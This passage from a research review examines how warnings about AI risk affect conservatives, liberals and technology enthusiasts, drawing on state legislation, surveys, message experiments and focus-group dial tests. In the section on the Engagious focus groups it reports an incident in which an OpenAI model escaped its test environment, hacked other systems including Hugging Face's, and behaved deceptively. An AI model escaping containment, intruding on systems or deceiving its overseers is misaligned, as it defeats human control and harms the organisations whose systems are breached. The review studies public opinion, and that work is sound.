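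| Colorado 2021, AI in insurance pricing | Insurers test for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | A pause on purchases by police and schools, with interim rules | Bipartisan |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to correct, so the bill's Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency instead. In Illinois and in the Colorado insurance debate, attention to racial discrimination brought out disagreements much older than AI. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a bill is more likely to win support from both parties if it presents AI as creating a new problem rather than worsening one the parties already fight over.

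Solution aversion, here a dislike of regulation, can't fully explain how Republicans voted on the two Colorado laws, because the stricter one, the 2022 facial recognition law, won more of their votes. In 2021, civil rights and consumer groups argued against the insurance industry, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it. This difference fits the idea that legislators take cues from which groups support a bill. But the 2022 law restricted police and schools, while the 2021 law restricted private businesses, so a conservative who dislikes government power could consistently support the 2022 law and oppose the 2021 one.

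Four debates are too few to separate these explanations, especially because the researchers looked only at bills that became law. The debates do suggest that a warning about families is safer than one about discrimination, at least until a remedy is proposed. For example, after a message about chatbots and children, Republicans might accept a labeling rule but reject a new federal agency.

### Attitudes to technology and worldviews

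People's expectations of AI seem to predict their views on regulation better than party does. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. That 40-point gap is larger than the 24-point gap between the parties.

The comparison favors expectations over party because it uses only the two extremes of the expectations scale, while each party includes people with all kinds of views. It is also unsurprising that people who expect harm want protection from it. A better test would be whether people's general trust in new technology predicts their views on AI.

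The limited evidence available doesn't suggest a sharp divide between people who like technology and everyone else. Navigator Research reports that even AI's heaviest users and biggest fans mostly want more regulation. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. But having worked in technology is a crude measure of enthusiasm for it, since some of these people presumably left the industry because they disliked it.

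Cultural worldviews may also divide opinion on AI, but these polls don't measure them. Kahan and his coauthors expected hierarchical individualists to admire technology and industry, which would make them relaxed about AI. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to hold that worldview, so they should have been the less worried party all along, but until 2025 they were the more worried one. People's views of how society should be ordered don't usually change within two years, so party cues or news about AI explain the shift more easily than worldview does. But worldviews may have begun to matter only when people learned that the debate was about regulating business.

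Worldview might explain the division among conservatives better than the division between parties. A conservative individualist has reason to want the government to leave AI companies alone, while a conservative who cares more about church, family and community has reason to distrust those companies. Toscano and Stone showed voters statements about AI without saying who made them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. Only 35% agreed with the White House adviser David Sacks that the country should help its AI companies win by cutting red tape. Researchers would need to ask the same questions alongside the two cultural cognition scales to find out whether worldview explains the answers.

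### Do enthusiasts have an identity to protect?

Most of the evidence suggests that technology enthusiasts simply expect AI to turn out well. A message could still backfire among them if they instead saw themselves as a group and treated warnings about AI as an attack on it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models labeled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value, then searched for points where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, the two sides mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects gradual development and countermeasures to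 keep the danger manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system and that there would be no second chance.

Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about AI companions than in those about extinction and jobs. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered. If ordinary people are similar, a message about a child's attachment to a chatbot could provoke more disagreement over values than one about human extinction, even though the harm is much closer to everyday life.

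The study can't show that the optimists had no identity at stake. Podcast guests are unusual, and the reasons they give in public may differ from the ones that led them to their opinions. Someone protecting a conclusion would also argue about forecasts and causes because, as Kunda explained, people need a case that could persuade a dispassionate observer. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them.

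Better evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. People who already had positive beliefs about these technologies responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people with negative beliefs responded more to the optimistic one. If enthusiasts were protecting an identity, they should have resisted the pessimistic statement most. The results better fit people who merely have different expectations, because an argument they haven't already accepted tells them more.

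This could be partly because people who were already pessimistic had little room to become more so. The statements were also about jobs, and people who like technology might react differently to the claim that AI could kill everyone. But the result gives campaigners no reason to expect a backfire among this group.

A small group may be an exception. Toscano and Stone also asked voters about the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 32% agreed. Someone who sincerely believes this would think slowing AI down is wrong as well as unnecessary, and might take a warning as an accusation. But many of those who agreed probably don't feel strongly about it, since only 8% of voters chose "exciting" as the word that best described AI. People whose friends, colleagues and income depend on AI are the most likely to have an identity at stake, but national polls include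 too few of them to tell whether they do.

### When nearness makes a technology more welcome

A message that makes AI feel near could also fail by making it seem familiar and useful. *Psychological Distance to Science Affects Science Evaluations* (Većkalov, Zarzeczna and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,511 people in Britain on the science of genetically modified food and, in the first experiment, nanotechnology in food. Participants read a short news article that presented the science as either close or distant. In the close version, the technology was already in use, and scientists in Britain were certain it would work and happy to discuss it with the public. In the distant version, scientists in Japan hoped it would be widely used by 2040 and discussed it with other scientists.

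The researchers had measured people's skepticism about a week earlier. In the first experiment, it fell after the close article for both technologies and didn't change detectably after the distant one. A larger experiment on genetically modified food, with 1,319 people, found the same pattern. Adjusted for people's earlier answers, skepticism averaged 3.73 out of 7 among readers of the close version and 3.84 among readers of the distant one. The difference was small, but it didn't clearly depend on people's trust in scientists, knowledge of science or spirituality.

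The articles differed in more than distance. Readers had good reason to prefer a technology that works today to one that scientists hope will work by 2040. Readers in the first experiment also thought the close article's author was trying to present the science more favorably. The experiments therefore show the combined effect of several differences, and can't show how much of it came from nearness in place or time alone.

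The articles were also favorable to the technology, while a warning about AI is not. Većkalov and colleagues argue that nearness makes a subject more personally relevant, and that relevance moves people's attitudes in the direction of the message. They cite research on an anti-smoking campaign, in which personal relevance was associated with a greater sense of risk. If they are right, a message that makes the harm feel near should make people more worried about AI.

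Campaigners often try to make the harm from AI feel near by making the technology feel near. Suppose a leaflet explains that AI already helps the reader's doctor spot tumors and the reader's children with their homework, then warns that the same technology could soon escape human control. These examples make AI feel close, but they also make it more appealing. A message such as "Criminals used AI to copy a local girl's voice and rob her grandmother" makes AI feel just as close without adding to its appeal.

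## AI risk messages tested on conservatives and liberals

Four randomized experiments, with more than 26,000 people in all, have compared warnings about AI with no warning. On average, the warnings made people more worried about AI or more likely to want politicians to act. Only one of the four has published results by political views, and it found no significant difference between left and right. Organizations that want the public to take AI risk seriously have also tested messages. They report more about conservatives and liberals, but they mostly use methods that can't detect a backfire.

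### Warnings compared with no warning

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

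The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31 points, which is about half as large relative to the length of the scale and was not significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. Concern about present harms didn't reliably change. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the larger third experiment found no such drop.

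The article reports no results by party or ideology, although Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and have put the data online. The third experiment alone, with 4,800 Americans, should be large enough to show a partisan backfire if there was one. Suppose its four groups were equal in size and each was half liberal and half conservative, which makes 600 people of each kind per group. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error of the headlines' effect on either side would be

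1.1 × √(1/600 + 1/600) ≈ 0.064 points,

and the standard error of the difference between the two sides would be √2 times that, or about 0.09. The data could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.25 points (2.8 × 0.09). If conservatives had not moved at all, liberals must have moved by 0.5 points to produce the average, a difference twice that size. A general backfire among conservatives would make the difference larger still, so a reanalysis could hardly miss it.

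A longer warning had a bigger effect in an experiment from May 2024 with about 3,000 American adults. Its risk message was a 405-word mock news article about what AI might do to jobs, health care, public safety and schools, where for instance students might no longer learn to write. Readers expected AI's effects on everyday life to be worse, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, than people who saw only a one-sentence definition of AI. They also thought it more important for the federal government to regulate AI, by 0.2 points. An article about the benefits made people more optimistic but didn't reduce their support for regulation. (In an earlier experiment, a single sentence warning that AI could end humanity had lowered support for developing it only from 58% to 55%.)

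The risk article dealt with the reader's job, doctor and local school, so it made the danger feel near in terms of whom it affects, and on average it didn't backfire. But the published results don't separate Republicans from Democrats. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while people in the control group had no article to skim. That left 1,330 people in the control group and 877 who had read about the risks, though part of that gap may have been planned. The experiment would have dropped readers who glanced at the headline, decided the article was alarmist and clicked to the next page, and those are the kind of readers who might react against it.

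A master's student at the University of Oxford who posts online as Johanna gave 1,200 Americans one of three articles about an AI catastrophe, or no article. The fearful article described only the dangers. The hopeful one focused on promising efforts to prevent them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised people's sense of risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated AI's threat to humanity extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

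Johanna gives no results by party, but the answers at the bottom of the scale are some evidence against a widespread backfire. If many readers had reacted against the fearful article, some of them should have answered "extremely low", but far fewer people chose that answer than in the control group. Some readers could still have moved from a 4 to a 3, which these answers wouldn't show. The result also counts against the idea that a frightening message without a solution generally makes people more skeptical, though a proper test would have to measure how strongly readers believe in a just world. The student, who tested many things without firm hypotheses, asks readers to be cautious.

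### Nearness in time

None of these experiments isolated the effect of nearness. Headlines about bias and headlines about extinction differ in subject as well as timing. *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* reports an online experiment that comes much closer to doing so. Participants read news coverage about the good and bad points of AI, set either in the near future or further off. Those who read the near version saw more risk in AI, but not more benefit.

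Even-handed coverage became more worrying when it presented its subject as closer, which is encouraging for campaigners. Construal level theory allows for this, because people who think about near events attend more to their drawbacks. However, comparing near and distant versions can't reveal a backfire, and the average response doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats responded alike.

### Change without a control group

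In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and the physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him. They surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%.

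The survey didn't ask about party or attitudes to technology, but it did ask how much people had already heard about the topic. Those who had heard a little raised their estimates by 12 points, while the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs by 4. Only two of the ten changed their answers, so this doesn't show that knowledgeable people resist the message. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who were surprised by the talk might have been more likely to say they had known little beforehand.

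Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pilot test in which 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic AI risk had made them more concerned. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds, and many will say yes to be agreeable. A control group couldn't answer the same question, because its members wouldn't have read the material, so it is better to ask both groups how concerned they are and compare the answers.

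### Why a ranking of messages can't show backfire

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilize the public on AI risk. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, asking which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling.

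Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last with most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

This method is good at separating messages when people would rate all of them highly if they could. But every question produces exactly one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message. If a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as least compelling, the points for all 18 messages add up to zero, even if every message made people less concerned. If Republicans chose whichever message would raise their concern the most, the two rows below, with invented effects on a scale from 0 to 10, would produce the same ranking.

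| Invented change in Republicans' concern | Jobs | Children | Weapons | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message works | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Two messages backfire | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Each message is one point lower in the second row than in the first, so both rows rank the messages the same way. A ranking shows how the messages differ from one another, but not any effect they share. To measure a shared effect, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message.

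The same problem affects comparisons between parties. If Trump voters rank weapons higher than other voters do, they must rank something else lower. They might care more about weapons than other voters do, or they might care equally about weapons but be less moved by messages about inequality. A campaigner with room for only one message can still use the ranking, as long as people know what would move them. The climate skeptics in the experiment with 60 news articles didn't know, since they expected a backfire from articles that in fact raised concern.

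Battiston and colleagues tested behavior more directly. In their experiment on political speeches, participants could choose one of three petitions about AI and automation, or none. A pessimistic speech about jobs, the theme that came first in the ranking, didn't noticeably increase the share willing to sign a petition (+0.8 percentage points, margin of error about 2.5). Trippenbach and colleagues offer a possible reason. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

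Messages about extinction may have done so badly because many people find it hard to picture AI killing everyone, or don't believe that it could. This seems more likely than one explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, that people avoid reminders of their own death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction are also reminders of death and did better. If the first explanation is right, evidence that AI systems can escape control should help.

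### An incident that convinced both sides

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups, one in late July and one in August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script to show how they respond from moment to moment. The scripts began with present problems such as harm to children, moved on to catastrophe and ended with six things the government could do.

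As evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August groups, details emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and both conservatives and liberals found the future risks plausible.

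A conservative who reasons like Ben in the earlier Bayesian example may dismiss an executive's warning as advertising, but a break-in that has already happened is harder to dismiss. Dislike of AI companies isn't an obvious reason for the conservatives' doubts, because by 2026 Republicans had a better opinion of OpenAI than Democrats did.

The incident also made the danger near in time, since part of it had already happened. It won over conservatives, the opposite of what the Lyme disease experiment found when it moved a problem from the next ten years to today. But this is much weaker evidence than an experiment's. Engagious didn't randomly assign the scripts, and it changed other things between rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which people liked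 better. The summary gives no scores or number of participants. No group answered the questions without hearing a script, so a backfire among a few quiet members could easily have gone unnoticed. People in focus groups also hear one another's opinions, which matters a great deal when testing whether they side with their group.

Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation after hearing about the dangers, but they were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. The measures were safety tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports, a switch to shut AI down in a crisis, stronger export controls on AI chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

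This hints at solution aversion. "More regulation" leaves people to imagine the remedy, and a conservative may imagine something worse than a shutdown switch. But to test for solution aversion, as Campbell and Kay did, Engagious would have had to end some scripts with "more regulation" and others with the six measures, then ask people how dangerous AI is. Instead, it reports how conservatives felt about the remedies themselves, and people may dislike a remedy without letting that affect their view of the danger.

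One result from July counts slightly against solution aversion. Participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the conservatives who doubted the danger did not doubt it because they disliked these measures. They may, however, have been thinking of harsher measures while they listened to the part about catastrophe.

In the groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and some conservative men worried that China would not regulate itself if the United States did. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so they seem to have objected to rules that only one country follows.

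### The same complaint with and without a remedy

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing solution aversion, though the institute had a different purpose. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. It set quotas for party, and each experiment had a control group that read no message. In the second experiment, 49% of participants were Democrats and 40% were Republicans, counting those who leaned toward each party.

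One message in the second experiment was a complaint that companies could build almost any AI they liked because there were so few rules, and that this harmed "Black, Brown, and low-income communities" most. It ended with a call to act now. Another message repeated the complaint almost word for word and added a paragraph about a future in which companies publish their data and have to meet regulations. Participants then rated statements about whether AI can be biased and harmful, as well as a list of policies. If solution aversion applies here, Republicans who read about the regulations should believe less in the harm than those who read only the complaint.

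The comparison is imperfect because a complaint about missing rules already suggests a remedy, and the added paragraph is hopeful as well as political. The groups were also small, since the second experiment divided 2,931 people among 12 messages and a control group, and only about 90 Republicans read each message. If scores on the organization's 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, comparing two such groups could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. The effect of changing the remedy in Kahan's geoengineering experiment, 0.17 standard deviations, would be about 3 points.

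FrameWorks Institute describes an analysis that compares each message with the control group across the whole sample, not within each party. Results by party would be especially interesting because these messages combined racial discrimination with corporate regulation, and discrimination was what turned AI bills into party-line votes in the state legislatures. That makes these messages good candidates for a backfire among Republicans. Results by party from the third experiment would also help, since one of its messages described AI's uses in everyday life and another added a passage about bias and the communities it harms to the same description. If only the second message divided the parties, the talk of discrimination would be the likely cause.

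People may also reject a remedy because they don't expect it to work. All three of Johanna's articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way existing agencies approve drugs. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though not significantly higher than after the others, seemingly in part because its readers thought regulation would be more effective. The conservative focus groups' mistrust of bureaucracy could reflect this kind of doubt as much as a clash of values. Some liberals shared it, fearing that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. If doubts about competence are the problem, campaigners should explain how a rule would work, and a conservative-sounding remedy won't help unless people expect it to succeed.

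Beliefs about AI can change what people think of a remedy, which is the reverse of solution aversion. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.

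*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies the proposed remedy but not the warning. It compares support for proposals that put safety or innovation first, that come from governments or private firms, and that apply nationally or internationally. The researchers predicted that people who see AI as a risk to society would prefer safety more strongly than people who see it as an opportunity. The experiment measures support for the proposals, so it can show which rules technology enthusiasts will tolerate but not whether rules they dislike make them doubt the danger.

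### Results by ideology, worldview and feelings about technology

Among the experiments that compared a warning with no message, only the one by Battiston and colleagues has published results that fit the formula for conditional effects, b1 + b3·P. Some of these results are for the cultural worldviews in Kahan's theory, so they are more useful here than results by party alone.

The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and greater wealth for "tech tycoons", and it promised policies to protect workers. The researchers presented it as a fictitious statement by a politician and named no party. The speech paired the risk with a remedy, and both the remedy and the villains would suit the left. On average, it made people 6.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to say that politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and 6.3 points more likely in the United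 States. When people gave their reasons, the share who mentioned job losses rose by 12 points across the three countries.

The researchers asked people whether they were on the left, in the center or on the right, and found no significant differences in how the three groups responded. This null result is more informative than most because the study was large enough to detect a big difference. If the groups were equal in size and the speech had no effect on the right, the left and center must have moved by about 10 points to produce the average of 6.7. With a sample of this size, the margin of error for the difference between the right and everyone else would be about 5 points, so a gap of 10 should have been obvious. A backfire on the right would have made the gap even wider.

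A backfire among American Republicans alone is harder to rule out, because Americans were only a third of the sample and combining their responses with those of Germans and Italians could have hidden it. About 37% of the Americans intended to vote Republican, which suggests that roughly 430 Republicans were in the control group and 345 read the pessimistic speech. That is enough to measure the effect on Republicans to within about 7 points, so a separate estimate could reveal a large backfire but not a small one.

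For worldviews and attitudes to technology, the published figures show how the speech affected people's willingness to sign a petition for protecting workers from AI. They cover the whole sample, egalitarians, individualists and people with negative feelings about technology. The effect on everyone else follows from the average. For example, the speech raised willingness by 0.9 points overall and by 1.9 points among egalitarians, who made up 57% of the sample. If x is the effect on the rest, whom the table treats as hierarchical, then

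0.57 × 1.9 + 0.43 × x = 0.9, so x ≈ −0.4.

In the table, P is 0 for the group expected to welcome the speech more and 1 for the group expected to resist it. The columns of figures show, in order, b1, b1 + b3 and b3, in percentage points with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Groups compared | Should welcome it (P = 0) | Should resist it (P = 1) | Difference (b3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and hierarchical | +1.9 (±2.5) | −0.4 (±2.9) | −2.3 (±3.9) |
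| Communitarian and individualist | +0.1 (±2.5) | +1.8 (±2.7) | +1.7 (±3.7) |
| Negative feelings about technology and everyone else | +4.5 (±4.5) | 0.0 (±2.2) | −4.5 (±5.0) |

Hierarchical people were the only group less willing to sign than their control group, and the 0.4-point difference is so far inside the margin of error that it is no evidence of a backfire. Individualists, who should object to a politician's plan to protect workers from the market, responded at least as well as communitarians. If cultural cognition governed the response, both worldview comparisons should have had a clearly negative b3, but neither did.

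The speech's effect differed most between people with negative feelings about technology and everyone else. It made the first group more willing to sign and had no measurable effect on the others, so the gap between them probably widened, as in the second invented case in the opening section. Even this difference may not be real, because it is within its margin of error. Another problem is that the researchers asked about feelings toward technology at the end of the survey, and a gloomy speech about AI could have pushed some readers into the negative group. That would add people whom the speech had impressed to the group and make its effect there look larger than it was. The worldview questions came before the speech, so they don't have this problem.

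These results are a limited guide to warnings about families or extinction. The speech was about jobs, and Battiston and colleagues collected the answers in October and early November 2024, before Republicans became the governing party and, according to several polls, less worried about AI than Democrats. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the speeches no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences.

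A new experiment would also do better to ask how serious people think the risk from AI is, rather than only whether AI is risky, as some polls do. In a July 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison poll, 87% of independents and almost as large a share of each party said AI was at least somewhat risky for society. With agreement that high, a message has little room to raise concern in any group.
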